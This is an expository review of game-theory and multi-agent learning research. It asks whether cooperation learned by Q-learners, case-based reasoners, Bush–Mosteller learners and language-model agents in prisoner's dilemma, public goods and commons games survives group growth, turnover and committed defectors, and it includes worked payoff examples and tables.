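# Does learned cooperation survive a change in the population? Evidence from learning agents in social dilemmas

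## Social dilemmas, learning agents and three ways a population can change

In a social dilemma, each member of a group gains by defecting, but all are worse off if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates. Fisheries, the atmosphere and public infrastructure are standard examples. Economists and biologists have long studied these dilemmas with people, animals and mathematical models, and computer scientists also study them with programs that learn. A learning agent starts with no rule about cooperating and adjusts its behaviour in response to the payoffs it receives. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) reviews theoretical work in which mutual cooperation is a common long-run outcome for a broad family of such learners, even in games where defecting gives a higher payoff in any single round.

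Learned cooperation is cooperation that arises from the agents' own experience, so it is adapted to the group in which they learned, including its size, its other members and the share of them who defected. Outside the laboratory, groups grow, members leave and are replaced, and some newcomers may never cooperate. Whether learned cooperation lasts through such changes depends on the game, on how the agents learn and on what changed.

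### The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

The smallest social dilemma of interest here is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither sees the other's choice first. Four letters stand for the payoffs: T (temptation) for defecting on a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection and S (sucker) for cooperating with a defector. In a prisoner's dilemma T is above R, R above P, and P above S. Izquierdo and colleagues use the values 4, 3, 1 and 0, which give a player these payoffs:

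| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 (R) | 0 (S) |
| **Player defects** | 4 (T) | 1 (P) |

A player scores one point more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does (4 against 3 if the other cooperates, 1 against 0 if the other defects). But if both defect, each gets 1, when each could have had 3 by cooperating. When the game is played once, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium (a combination of choices from which no player gains by departing alone). Players may defect out of greed, because T exceeds R, or out of fear, because P exceeds S. The difference matters once strangers arrive, since a player who doesn't want to exploit a newcomer may still defect out of fear of what the newcomer will do.

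The public goods game carries the same conflict over to groups. In the version that Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, use, each of *n* players holds one unit and either contributes it or keeps it. The game multiplies the contributions by a factor *k* and shares the result equally among all *n* players, free-riders included. If *c* players contribute, then

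payoff of a contributor = k · c / n

payoff of a free-rider = k · c / n + 1

With four players (*n* = 4) and a factor of 2 (*k* = 2), each player gets 2 if all contribute and keeps 1 if nobody does. If three contribute, each of them gets 1.5 and the free-rider gets 2.5. A contributed unit returns only *k*/*n* to its giver, here 0.5, so keeping the unit always leaves the individual better off. The game is a social dilemma whenever *k* lies between 1 and *n*, because the group gains from contributions when *k* is above 1 and the giver loses when *k* is below *n*.

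### Why repetition makes cooperation possible

Suppose two players meet repeatedly, and each values a payoff one round later at a fraction δ, between 0 and 1, of the same payoff now. When this discount factor is near 1, the future counts almost as much as the present. Because the players meet repeatedly, each can base its choice on what the other did before. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy of this kind, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

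Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates gets 3 in every round, for a total of 3/(1 − δ). A player who always defects gets 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Always cooperating is at least as good as always defecting when δ is at least 1/3. The threshold is also 1/3 when the alternative is to switch between defection and cooperation, which yields 4 and 0 in turn. A moderately patient player therefore does best by cooperating with tit-for-tat.

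*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) lists four virtues of tit-for-tat. It gains from cooperators without being easy for defectors to exploit, it earns cooperative payoffs with other conditional cooperators, it lets cooperation resume after an accidental defection, and it is simple enough for a partner to understand. But if both players use tit-for-tat and one defects by mistake, the other copies the defection in the next round, the first copies that one a round later, and the two keep taking turns retaliating until another mistake ends the cycle.

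The folk theorem of game theory generalizes such examples. If a game repeats without a known end and the players are patient enough, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium as long as it gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player, because the others can punish anyone who deviates. With more than two players, the theorem also requires a mild extra condition. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium too, and the theorem does not predict which of the many equilibria a group of learners will reach.

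This kind of equilibrium does not withstand every change either. Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation earn exactly the same against a tit-for-tat player, so both are best replies for a patient player. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore go too far when they remark that two tit-for-tat players are not in equilibrium because the best reply is to cooperate always. But because the two strategies tie, an agent can drift from conditional to unconditional cooperation without losing anything as long as everyone cooperates, and the drift is invisible until a defector appears.

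Groups make reciprocity harder. A player in a public goods game who responds to a free-rider by withholding its own contribution hurts the contributors as much as the free-rider. *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation in the spatial public goods game* (2011) says that group interactions also "blur the trails of those who defect". In the games of Willis and colleagues, each player sees only how many others cooperated in the last round. When anonymous strangers are randomly paired each round, a player cannot even direct its response at the one who defected.

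### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a payoff and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high payoffs. In this way it learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action from what it has observed.

In Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, the agent keeps a table with one number for every combination of a state *s* (what it currently observes) and an action *a*. The number Q(s, a) estimates how much the agent will earn, now and later, if it takes that action in that state. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, write the update after each round as follows:

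Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ (1 − δ) · r + δ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here *r* is the payoff just received, s′ is the new state, and the last term is the highest estimate for any action a′ in that state. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The factor (1 − δ) only keeps the estimates on the same scale as the payoffs, and many versions leave it out.

In an invented example, both players cooperated last round, and the agent's current estimate for defecting is 2.0. It defects and receives 4. Its partner has now just suffered a defection, and the agent's best estimate in this new state is only 1.2. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, the bracket comes to 0.4 + 1.08 = 1.48, and the estimate for defecting falls from 2.0 to about 1.95. It falls even though the agent received the highest payoff in the game, because of what tends to follow a defection. In this way, a learner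 with no concept of reciprocity can come to take a partner's reciprocity into account.

The agent mostly takes the action with the higher estimate, but it also needs to explore by trying an action with a lower estimate. Meylahn and Schäfer's agents choose at random with a small probability ε and otherwise take the action with the higher estimate.

Whether a Q-learner can reciprocate depends on what its state contains. Meylahn and Schäfer's Q-learners observe both players' last moves, which gives four states and sixteen deterministic strategies. With suitable payoffs and discounting, three of these strategies can be in equilibrium with a copy of themselves: always defect; Grim Trigger, which here cooperates only after mutual cooperation; and win-stay, lose-shift, which also cooperates after mutual defection and so recovers cooperation after a slip. In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based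 adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026), the state is only the agent's own last move, so the Q-table has two rows and two columns. These agents cannot treat a partner that has just cooperated differently from one that has just defected.

A case-based learner stores past situations with its actions and their results, then picks the action that worked best in the stored cases most like the present one. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead of a table of values, and the network can take a video game's screen as input. In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses the actions or writes the strategy.

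When several agents learn together, each must adapt to partners whose behaviour is also changing. Small initial differences can determine the outcome. In *Collective cooperative intelligence*, Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025) model two learners in a public goods game where defection can cause an environmental collapse. For discount factors from about 0.7 to 0.85, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. Near the boundary between starting points that lead to cooperation and those that lead to defection, a tiny difference in one agent's initial willingness to cooperate determines which outcome both agents reach. They suggest that the same dynamics can describe what happens when new agents join a group that has already trained, and that the newcomers may move the boundary.

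### Three population changes

A population can change in size, in membership, or in the share of its members who defect. The cleanest way to change that share is to add committed defectors, agents that always defect and never learn.

Experiments often change two of these at once. Adding agents to an existing group makes it larger but also brings in newcomers who lack the group's shared history. Willis and colleagues instead compare separately assembled groups of 4 and 64, so no group in their test grows. Replacing an agent can also change more than one thing. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes a cooking task in which an unfamiliar agent takes the place of a familiar one. The newcomer may be willing to help but not know the others' habits. *Social Priors* (2026) instead replaced one of five language-model agents sharing a fishery with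 an agent trained to be antisocial. Groups that otherwise sustained the fish stock then all failed to last the simulation's twelve months. This replacement combined turnover with a rise in defection, so the collapse alone does not show how much each contributed. A control with a cooperative newcomer would separate the two effects.

### Persistence, recovery and exploitability

"Does cooperation survive?" can mean three things, and a group can do well on one and badly on another.

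Persistence means that cooperation continues while the changed conditions last. Measuring it requires a comparison with an unchanged group, since learned cooperation can fade even when the population stays the same. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025), for example, studies transient cooperation between two Q-learners playing the prisoner's dilemma, with no agents joining or leaving.

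Recovery means that cooperation returns after a shock has passed. *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues, 2024) measures the decline and the return separately. It compares the group's welfare with that of an undisturbed group, once from the shock to the lowest point and once from there to a set recovery time. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) keeps the same division. Both papers then merge the two ratios into one score, which loses information. Suppose a shock comes at step 10, the decline takes ten steps and the recovery period another ten. Under the 2024 formula, a group that falls to 40% of normal welfare and then returns to 100% gets the same score, 0.8, as a group that stays at 70% throughout and never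 recovers.

If a change causes cooperation to collapse, reversing the change may not restore it. In the model of Barfuss and colleagues, two learners switch from defection to cooperation when the discount factor slowly rises to about 0.83, but as it falls again they keep cooperating until about 0.7. Between those values, their behaviour depends on whether they were already cooperating or defecting. The model varies the discount factor but not the population, so it shows only that learners can behave this way. If a temporary influx of defectors pushed a group past a similar threshold, their departure alone would not restore cooperation.

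Exploitability concerns the cooperators' own payoffs and how much a defector can gain at their expense. Over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma above, an unconditional cooperator facing a committed defector gets 0 and the defector gets 40. Tit-for-tat is exploited only in the first round and ends with 9 against the defector's 13, whereas two cooperators would get 30 each. High cooperation and high exploitation can easily occur together. In the four-player public goods game, three contributors who support a free-rider get 1.5 each. This is still more than the 1 they would get if everyone kept their unit, so they may continue contributing. If they do, the group's cooperation rate will stay at 75% despite the exploitation. A group in which everyone defects has no exploitation because it has no cooperators.

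### Frozen policies and unfamiliar partners

Many experiments train agents first and then test them with learning switched off. Such a frozen policy can still respond to other agents, but experience no longer changes how it responds. Tit-for-tat, for example, is a fixed rule that answers every defection with a defection. The strategies that Willis and colleagues collect from language models are also fixed in advance and can react to the history of the game.

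Frozen cooperators cannot learn to defect after a run of bad experiences, so their cooperation may look sturdier than it would among learners. It may also look weaker, because they cannot learn to stop helping a defector or work out a newcomer's habits. A test with frozen policies shows how a group first responds to a change, but not how the group would behave if its members kept learning.

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues compared two kinds of agent in a game where apples regrow more slowly as fewer remain, and two bots that overharvest join temporarily. Among agents trained beforehand by reinforcement learning, the supply of apples followed the same trend after the bots left as before. Among language-model agents, the trend turned back towards that of the undisturbed group, and these agents scored higher on the merged measure for all three lengths of visit. However, the curves average only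 five episodes, and the trained agents generally did better when the disturbance was a loss of apples. The result therefore suggests that the language-model agents adjusted better to the overharvesting bots, but it is little evidence that they are more resilient in general.

Agents whose exploration decays during training fall between frozen and freely learning agents. Meylahn and Schäfer point out that many studies of pricing algorithms use such agents. Their behaviour settles, which makes it easy to report, but they become less able to adapt to changes in their environment or in one another. If exploration continues, the agents keep moving between strategies, so Meylahn and Schäfer measure the fraction of time spent in cooperative strategies. They find that cooperation can dominate by this measure even when exploration never stops.

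Agents that do well with their training partners may have learned little beyond how to play with those partners. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) measured this by running the same two-player training several times, changing only the random seed, and then pairing players from different runs. In a game of laser tag, the mismatched pairs earned 34% less reward than the original pairs on the smallest map and 72% less on the largest. In an apple-gathering game without tagging, they lost almost nothing, which the researchers presume is because that game needs no coordination. Cooperation based on reciprocity is probably more like laser tag than apple gathering, since its value depends on how the other player responds.

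*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) also reports that agents that always trained with the same partners could not cooperate with a new one. By 2022, there was a standard test for this problem. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) warns that without such tests, researchers may mistake agents that "overfit to one another's behavior" for progress. Its test suite places trained agents among unfamiliar ones without retraining, sometimes as the majority and sometimes as the minority.

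Not every study finds this failure. In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, LeRoy and Kolb (2025) independently trained agents on a task in which observers help drones to catch moving targets. The average score was 125 with the usual teammates and 129 when an unseen teammate stepped in. Scores varied so much between episodes (the standard deviations exceed the averages) that the test could have missed a sizeable loss, and the teammates shared a goal, so they had no incentive to defect. Still, agents that score well with their training partners may or may not do so with others, and only a test with other partners can show which.

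### What a larger group changes

In a public goods game, the claim that larger groups cooperate less is incomplete, because enlarging the group always changes something else too.

With a multiplication factor of 2, each contributed unit returns 2/4 = 0.5 to its giver in a group of 4, but only 2/64, or about 0.03, in a group of 64. The giver's net loss per unit therefore rises from 0.5 to about 0.97. Keeping the private return at 0.5 in the larger group requires a factor of 32, which also raises what each player receives when everyone contributes one unit from 2 to 32.

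| Players | Factor | Return to the giver of one unit | Payoff to each if all contribute | Contributors needed for a contributor to get 1, the payoff when nobody gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 64 | 2 | 0.03 | 2 | 32 |
| 64 | 32 | 0.5 | 32 | 2 |

The last column shows how many agents must contribute before any of them is as well off as in a group of free-riders, which matters for how cooperation might start or restart. With the factor fixed, the number is 32 in a group of 64, but with the private return fixed, it is two in a group of any size.

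Experiments with people show that larger groups can cooperate more or less than smaller ones, depending on what is held fixed as the group grows. In *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* (Barcelo and Capraro, 2014), online participants played a single round. With the private return held at 0.5, they gave on average 6.91 of their 10 cents in groups of 40, but 3.92 cents in groups of 4. In another game, a cooperator paid 10 cents to give the other players a total of 30 cents to share, regardless of how many there were. In this game, 41% of participants cooperated in groups of two and 26% in groups of eleven. A follow-up, *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect* (2015), suggests that groups of intermediate size may cooperate most when the benefit rises quickly with the first contributions and then levels off, as is closer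 to the case for many real public goods.

These participants played once and had no chance to learn, so the effects may not run in the same direction for learning agents. But for learning agents too, the private return falls as the group grows if the factor stays fixed. Willis and colleagues keep the factor at 2 while increasing group size from 4 to 256, which lowers the private return from 0.5 to less than 0.01. A fall in contributions across those groups would combine the effect of group size with that of a much lower private return.

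## Case-based reasoners in two-player and ten-player games

Izquierdo, Gotts and Polhill (2004), in *Case-Based Reasoning, Social Dilemmas, and a New Equilibrium Concept*, simulated case-based learners, which consult single past experiences instead of the running estimates in a Q-table. The method comes from cognitive science, and Guilfoos and Pape (2016) found in *Predicting human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma using case-based decision theory* that a related theory fits people's play in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The rules are simple enough to follow by hand, so we can work out how the agents would respond to population changes that the simulations left out.

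### How the agents decide

After every round, an agent stores a case with four parts: the round number, the situation it was in, what it did and the payoff it got. The situation includes the agent's own move and the number of other players who defected, for each of the last few rounds. A setting called memory length fixes how many rounds a situation covers, but does not limit how many cases an agent can store. With two players, there are four possible situations at a memory length of one and 1,024 at a memory length of five.

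Two situations count as similar only if they match exactly. The agent retrieves the most recent matching case for each action and then follows one of three rules:

1. If it has no matching case, it chooses at random, with equal chances.
2. If it has tried only one action in this situation, it compares the latest payoff with its aspiration level, the payoff it needs to be satisfied. It repeats the action if the payoff reached that level and tries the other action if not.
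3. If it has tried both actions, it takes the one with the higher latest payoff.

These rules don't average over past cases, so one bad recent experience outweighs any number of good older ones. The agents also don't try to predict what their partner will do. If they did, they would always defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

### One situation, visit by visit

Suppose the payoffs are again 4, 3, 1 and 0, and agents A and B both have an aspiration level of 2, between P and R. Both face this situation for the first time, so each chooses at random.

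If both cooperate, each gets 3, which is enough, and they cooperate on every later visit. If both defect, each gets 1, which is too little. Both therefore cooperate on the second visit, get 3 and carry on cooperating, because 3 is more than 1. The trouble starts when they choose differently:

| Visit | A | B | Payoffs (A, B) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 4 | Both choose at random |
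| 2 | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | A's 0 was too little; B's 4 was enough |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | 4, 0 | A's latest payoffs are 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating; B's 1 was too little |
| 4 and later | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | Each has a 0 on record for cooperating and a higher payoff for defecting |

B tries cooperating on the third visit, but by then A has recorded a payoff of 0 for cooperating and has no reason to try it again. Whenever the aspiration level is above S, an agent that has cooperated with a defector in some situation never cooperates in that situation again, because defecting always yields at least P. For this reason, Izquierdo, Gotts and colleagues (2004) call the agents "particularly unforgiving" in the companion working paper *Social dilemmas*.

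### Why both cooperation and defection can last

Izquierdo and colleagues call both endings above strictly undominated outcomes. An outcome is strictly undominated if every player gets at least the largest payoff it can guarantee itself, so no player could be certain of a higher payoff by switching actions. In the prisoner's dilemma that guaranteed payoff is P, since a player who defects gets at least 1.

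Mutual cooperation qualifies because a player who has 3 might get 4 by defecting, but might also get 1. Mutual defection qualifies because a player who has 1 might get 3 by cooperating, but might also get 0. If only one player cooperates, however, that player gets 0 and would certainly do better by defecting, so this outcome doesn't qualify. Mutual cooperation thus passes this test even though it is not a Nash equilibrium of the single round. (If the aspiration level equals the guaranteed payoff, the strictly undominated outcomes are also the self-reinforcing equilibria of reinforcement learners, in which every player's payoff reaches its aspiration level.)

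Izquierdo and colleagues prove that a broad class of case-based learners can settle only on strictly undominated outcomes, and could settle on any of them. The theory therefore rules out lasting exploitation but does not determine whether the learners will cooperate or defect. The researchers conjecture that if more sophisticated agents each learned that the other won't accept a payoff of 0, both could disregard the one-sided outcomes, leaving mutual cooperation as the only reasonable choice. But they do not explain how a pair stuck in mutual defection would get out.

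Results from two other games suggest that fear is a bigger obstacle to cooperation than greed for these agents. In Chicken, S is above P, so a player may defect out of greed but not out of fear. The companion paper finds that agents with an aspiration level above S and no higher than T always end up cooperating there. In Stag Hunt, R is above T, which removes greed but leaves fear, and the agents can still get stuck in mutual defection.

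### Aspiration, memory and a shared view

With an aspiration level above P, a pair learns to cooperate in a given situation if both happen to make the same first choice, which has a probability of one half. With a level between S and P, mutual defection is already good enough, so the pair cooperates only if both start by cooperating, with a probability of one quarter. One might expect overall cooperation rates of 50% and 25%, whatever the memory length. The simulations, with 10,000 runs for each memory length above one, gave a different picture:

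| Aspiration level | Chance of learning to cooperate in a given situation | Effect of a longer memory on overall cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| S or lower | 1/4 | None |
| Above S, up to P | 1/4 | Lowers it |
| Above P, up to R | 1/2 | Raises it |
| Above R, up to T | 1/2 | Lowers it |
| Above T | 1/2 | Raises it |

In the third and fourth rows, the agents end up with the same behaviour in every situation but get there differently. If the aspiration level is above R, two agents that start by cooperating are dissatisfied with their payoff of 3, so both defect on the second visit and return to cooperation on the third. This adds mutual defections to their recent history, which determines the situation they face next. Once the agents have an aspiration level above S, the only situations that can repeat forever are a run of mutual defections and a run of mutual cooperation. If mutual defection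 were three times as likely as mutual cooperation in each round, and rounds were independent, a run of five mutual defections would be 243 times as likely as a run of five mutual cooperations. Rounds are not independent, and Izquierdo and colleagues present this as a likely explanation, not a proof.

Cooperation was most common when the aspiration level was just above P, the payoff for mutual defection. Agents need to be dissatisfied with mutual defection but content with mutual cooperation. The effect of memory length also varies among language-model agents. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that access to a longer history lowered cooperation in 18 of 28 model-game combinations.

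Izquierdo and colleagues also tested agents that recorded only their partner's moves and agents that recorded only their own. Both kinds cooperated much less than agents that recorded both players' moves, and the gap widened with memory length. Two agents with full records always agree on whether a situation is new, but with partial records a situation may be familiar to one agent and new to the other, which then chooses at random. Eventually an agent defects at random while its partner cooperates, and the partner never cooperates in that situation again. This experiment is the closest the paper comes to testing a newcomer, to whom every situation is new.

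### A committed defector

The paper does not test committed defectors or turnover. The results that follow here and those for newcomers are derived from its algorithm, not reported in the paper.

Suppose two agents with an aspiration level of 2 have settled into cooperation, and a committed defector replaces one of them. The remaining agent cooperates in the first round, because cooperating last earned it 3 in this situation, and gets 0. Any other cases it has may lead it to cooperate in further situations, but only once in each, because its latest payoff from cooperating there is then 0 and defecting always pays more. With a memory length of one, it can face only three situations from the swap onward: mutual cooperation, its own cooperation against a defection, and mutual defection, so it loses at most three rounds to the defector. With a memory length of five, the limit is 37 rounds.

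So the learner soon protects itself, but cooperation ends. It protects itself only if its aspiration level is above S. An agent that is satisfied with 0 and has never tried defecting in this situation would keep cooperating with the defector forever.

The learner also keeps defecting after the defector leaves. Its first 0 came straight after a run of mutual cooperation, so from then on it defects after every such run, whoever its partner is. With a memory length of one and an aspiration level of 2, it also learns to defect after mutual defection, because it tries cooperating there and gets 0. If another agent of the same kind then replaces the defector, the new pair eventually defects forever. This learner therefore does well on exploitability, but not on persistence or recovery.

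A simulation with a similar learner supports the first part of the derivation. In *Learning the dynamics of Prisoner's Dilemma*, Yu and Gonzalez used agents that weight all remembered payoffs of an action by how often and how recently they occurred. Over 100 rounds with a partner that always defected, these agents quickly learned to defect. They also learned to defect against a partner that always cooperated, so their defection was not specifically a defence. By contrast, the case-based agent, with an aspiration level of 2, is satisfied with a payoff of either 3 or 4 from an unconditional cooperator, so it sticks with whichever action it tries first.

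### A newcomer without memories

Suppose an agent is replaced by one that follows the same rules, with the same aspiration level of 2, rather than by a defector, but the new agent has no stored cases. Suppose also that it can see the last few rounds, so it knows which situation it is in.

The remaining agent (the veteran) cooperates, because cooperating earned it 3 last time. The newcomer has no matching case and chooses at random. If it cooperates, both get 3, the same situation recurs in the next round, and the newcomer repeats what worked. Cooperation then continues indefinitely.

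If the newcomer defects, the two follow the table above, with the veteran as A and the newcomer as B:

- On the first visit, the veteran gets 0 and the newcomer 4.
- On the second, the veteran defects because cooperating last paid 0, and the newcomer defects because 4 was enough. Both get 1.
- On the third, the veteran defects again. The newcomer finds 1 too little, tries cooperating and gets 0.
- From the fourth visit on, both defect.

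The result is the same whether or not the veteran had defected in this situation before. If it had, it got 1 from mutual defection on the way to cooperation, which is still more than 0. So cooperation after a run of mutual cooperation survives one replacement with probability one half. Each further replacement, if they come one at a time, halves the chance again, so it is one in eight after three replacements in total.

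The four visits need not be consecutive. Once the newcomer has defected, the last rounds are no longer all cooperative, and the pair can return to an unbroken run of cooperation only by cooperating in other situations. Cooperation may survive in those situations. With a memory length of one, for example, the pair may learn to cooperate after mutual defection, and it will then alternate between cooperation and defection from round to round. If the veteran has never received 0 after a mutual defection, the three possible long-run results are full cooperation (probability 1/2), alternation (1/4) and permanent defection (1/4). The average cooperation rate is therefore 62.5%, compared with a little over 50%, calculated the same way, for two agents that both start without cases. Replacing one member thus removes most of the old pair's advantage over strangers.

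Learned defection is much more robust. A veteran that already has a 0 on record for cooperating in a situation will defect there whatever the newcomer does. The newcomer may cooperate at once and get 0, or it may defect, find the payoff of 1 too low, and get 0 when it cooperates on the next visit. Either way, it learns to defect after at most two visits and can pass this on to the veteran's replacement. Mutual defection can therefore outlast the agents that first learned it, whereas cooperation has only an even chance of surviving each replacement.

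A newcomer that cannot see the rounds before its arrival has to choose at random until it has built up a history of its own. Cooperation continues uninterrupted only if the newcomer happens to cooperate in all of these rounds, which has a probability of 1/4 with a memory length of one and 1/64 with a memory length of five.

Izquierdo and colleagues also ran versions without any randomness, in which agents always cooperate or always defect in new situations. A newcomer that cooperates by default would always preserve the veteran's cooperation, while one that defects by default would always break it. Two agents that defect by default do reach stable cooperation when they start together with an aspiration level above P, because they start alike and always act alike, so neither ever cooperates alone. But their cooperation cannot survive the arrival of a third agent identical to them at the start.

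The simulation program could in principle have been used to test turnover. According to its user guide, Gotts, Izquierdo and Polhill's *CASD Model 0*, agents with negative wealth leave and new ones take their places. The schedule in the 2004 paper does not include this step, and all the payoffs in the guide's examples are positive, so no agent's wealth would have fallen.

### When agents occasionally experiment

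Under the original rules, once a pair has finished learning, it repeats the same cycle for as long as it stays together, so any later loss of cooperation must come from a change in the population. This stability depends on the agents never exploring. When Izquierdo and Gotts (2006) let agents explore occasionally in *The Implications of Case-Based Reasoning in Strategic Contexts*, only some of the outcomes possible without exploration persisted in the long run.

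For the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is not among them. Izquierdo (2008), in *Advancing Learning and Evolutionary Game Theory with an Application to Social Dilemmas*, a doctoral thesis, calculated how often both agents cooperate in the long run if each occasionally acts at random:

| Probability of experimenting in a round | Long-run rate of mutual cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 5% |
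| 0.01 | about 0.5% |
| 0.001 | about 0.05% |

Rarer experiments thus make long-run cooperation rarer. Under this algorithm, one agent's experimental defection is enough to give the other a 0 and end cooperation in that situation. To restore it, both agents have to cooperate experimentally in the same round, so that each gets 3. If each agent experiments once in 1,000 rounds, this happens much less often than a single experimental defection.

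Izquierdo concludes more generally, from this and similar results with reinforcement learners, that an outcome lasts if a player who departs from it hurts itself but not the others. When one player departs from mutual defection, it loses 1 and the other gains, so the other has no reason to change. When one player departs from mutual cooperation, the other loses 3 and does change. A newcomer's random first defection has the same effect as an experiment, except that turnover concentrates the random choices around the newcomer's arrival.

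As long as the agents share the same view of the situation, their memory length and aspiration level affect how soon they approach the long-run rate, but not the rate itself. Izquierdo measured cooperation between rounds 1,001 and 1,100 and found that a thousand rounds could be too few to approach that rate when the memory length was five. In a short experiment, such agents might look stable even though their cooperation was disappearing.

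### Ten agents sharing a commons

For larger groups, Izquierdo and colleagues used a game they call the Tragedy of the Commons. Everyone receives a reward as long as no more than M members defect, and a defector always gets a little more than a cooperator in the same round. Gotts and colleagues suggest payoffs of 9 for cooperating, 10 for defecting and 10 for the reward. A cooperator then gets 19 with the reward and 9 without it, and a defector gets 20 or 10.

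Unlike in the public goods game, a player sometimes does better by cooperating. If exactly M others defect, one more defection would lose everyone the reward, so the player gets 19 by cooperating and only 10 by defecting. The game therefore has two kinds of Nash equilibrium, one in which everyone defects and one in which exactly M players do.

In groups of ten with a memory length of one, the agents rarely earned the reward when M was low and almost always did when M was six or more. Groups of five and 25 gave similar results. At every aspiration level, groups of 25 earned the reward in more than 80% of rounds on average when M was at least 15, and in more than 99% when M was at least 19.

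A high reward rate at a high M is weak evidence of learning, because agents choosing at random would also earn the reward in most rounds. If ten agents tossed coins, six or fewer would defect in 83% of rounds. With 25 agents, 15 or fewer would defect in 89% of rounds and 19 or fewer in 99.8%. Comparing aspiration levels gives better evidence. Agents whose aspiration level was above a defector's payoff without the reward earned the reward more often than agents choosing at random, and they did best when it was only slightly above.

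None of these groups grew during a run, but the coin-tossing figures show that the effect of growth would depend heavily on whether M grew too. If a group went from ten to 25 members and the commons could still bear only six defectors, members choosing at random would earn the reward in fewer than 1% of rounds, down from 83%. If the limit rose in proportion, to 15, they would earn it slightly more often than in the group of ten. After growth, the old members would also face numbers of defectors they had never seen, and would have to choose at random until they had relevant cases.

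The effect of having committed defectors from the start of a run follows from the rules. If a group of ten with M at six contains two of them, the group earns the reward only when at most four of the other eight defect. Each learner also sees two extra defectors in every round, but this only relabels its situations, so the eight behave exactly like a separate group of eight with M at four. If its members chose by coin toss, such a group would earn the reward in 64% of rounds. If the learners do sustain the reward, the committed defectors get 20 in each of those rounds and the cooperators get 19, so cooperation and free-riding can persist together.

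How gradually the loss occurs depends on what the agents can see. Izquierdo and colleagues placed ten agents on a small grid with wrapped edges, where each saw only its five nearest neighbours, although the reward still depended on the whole group. The agents needed a higher M to earn the reward reliably, and the change from rarely to almost always earning it was much more abrupt. Each committed defector uses up one of the permitted defections, so a single one might make a group just above this threshold lose nearly all its rewards.

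## Reinforcement learners with aspiration levels

A case-based agent judges an action by one remembered payoff, so being exploited once can permanently end its cooperation in that situation. An even simpler learner's policy is a single number, the probability that it will cooperate, which goes up or down after every payoff. Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller published the original rule in 1955. The sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache adapted it to two-player social dilemmas in *Learning dynamics in social dilemmas* (2002). Izquierdo and colleagues replicated that model in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* and examined how slow learning and occasional mistakes affect it.

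A Bush–Mosteller learner does not observe its partner and learns only from its own actions and payoffs. A new partner can therefore affect its behavior only by changing its payoffs.

### The update rule

After each round, the agent compares its payoff with its aspiration level A, which stays fixed, and scales the difference to lie between −1 and 1. The result is called the stimulus:

s = (payoff − A) / (largest distance between A and any of T, R, P and S)

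A positive stimulus makes the agent more likely to repeat the action it just took, and a negative one makes it less likely. If the agent took that action with probability p, and l is a learning rate between 0 and 1, the new probability is

p + (1 − p) · l · s, if s is positive

p + p · l · s, if s is negative

Take the usual payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, an aspiration level of 2 and a learning rate of 0.5, and let both players start with a probability of 0.5. If both cooperate, each gets 3. The largest distance between 2 and any payoff is 2, so the stimulus is (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5, and the probability of cooperating rises to 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.625. The same arithmetic gives the other three cases:

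| What happened | Player's payoff | Stimulus | New probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Player cooperated, other defected | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Player defected, other cooperated | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Both defected | 1 | −0.5 | 0.625 |

Mutual defection raises the probability of cooperating as much as mutual cooperation does, because a payoff of 1 is below both players' aspiration level and makes them less likely to defect again. When the players choose differently, the defector's payoff of 4 is above its aspiration level and the cooperator's 0 is below, so both become more likely to defect. With these numbers, two players who start with equal probabilities of cooperating therefore always have equal probabilities.

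### Two kinds of equilibrium

Macy and Flache found that this process has two kinds of attractor, which Izquierdo and colleagues later defined exactly. In a self-reinforcing equilibrium, each player takes one action with certainty and gets more than their aspiration level, so neither ever changes. Mutual cooperation is the only such equilibrium in the worked game, because no other outcome gives both players more than their aspiration level of 2.

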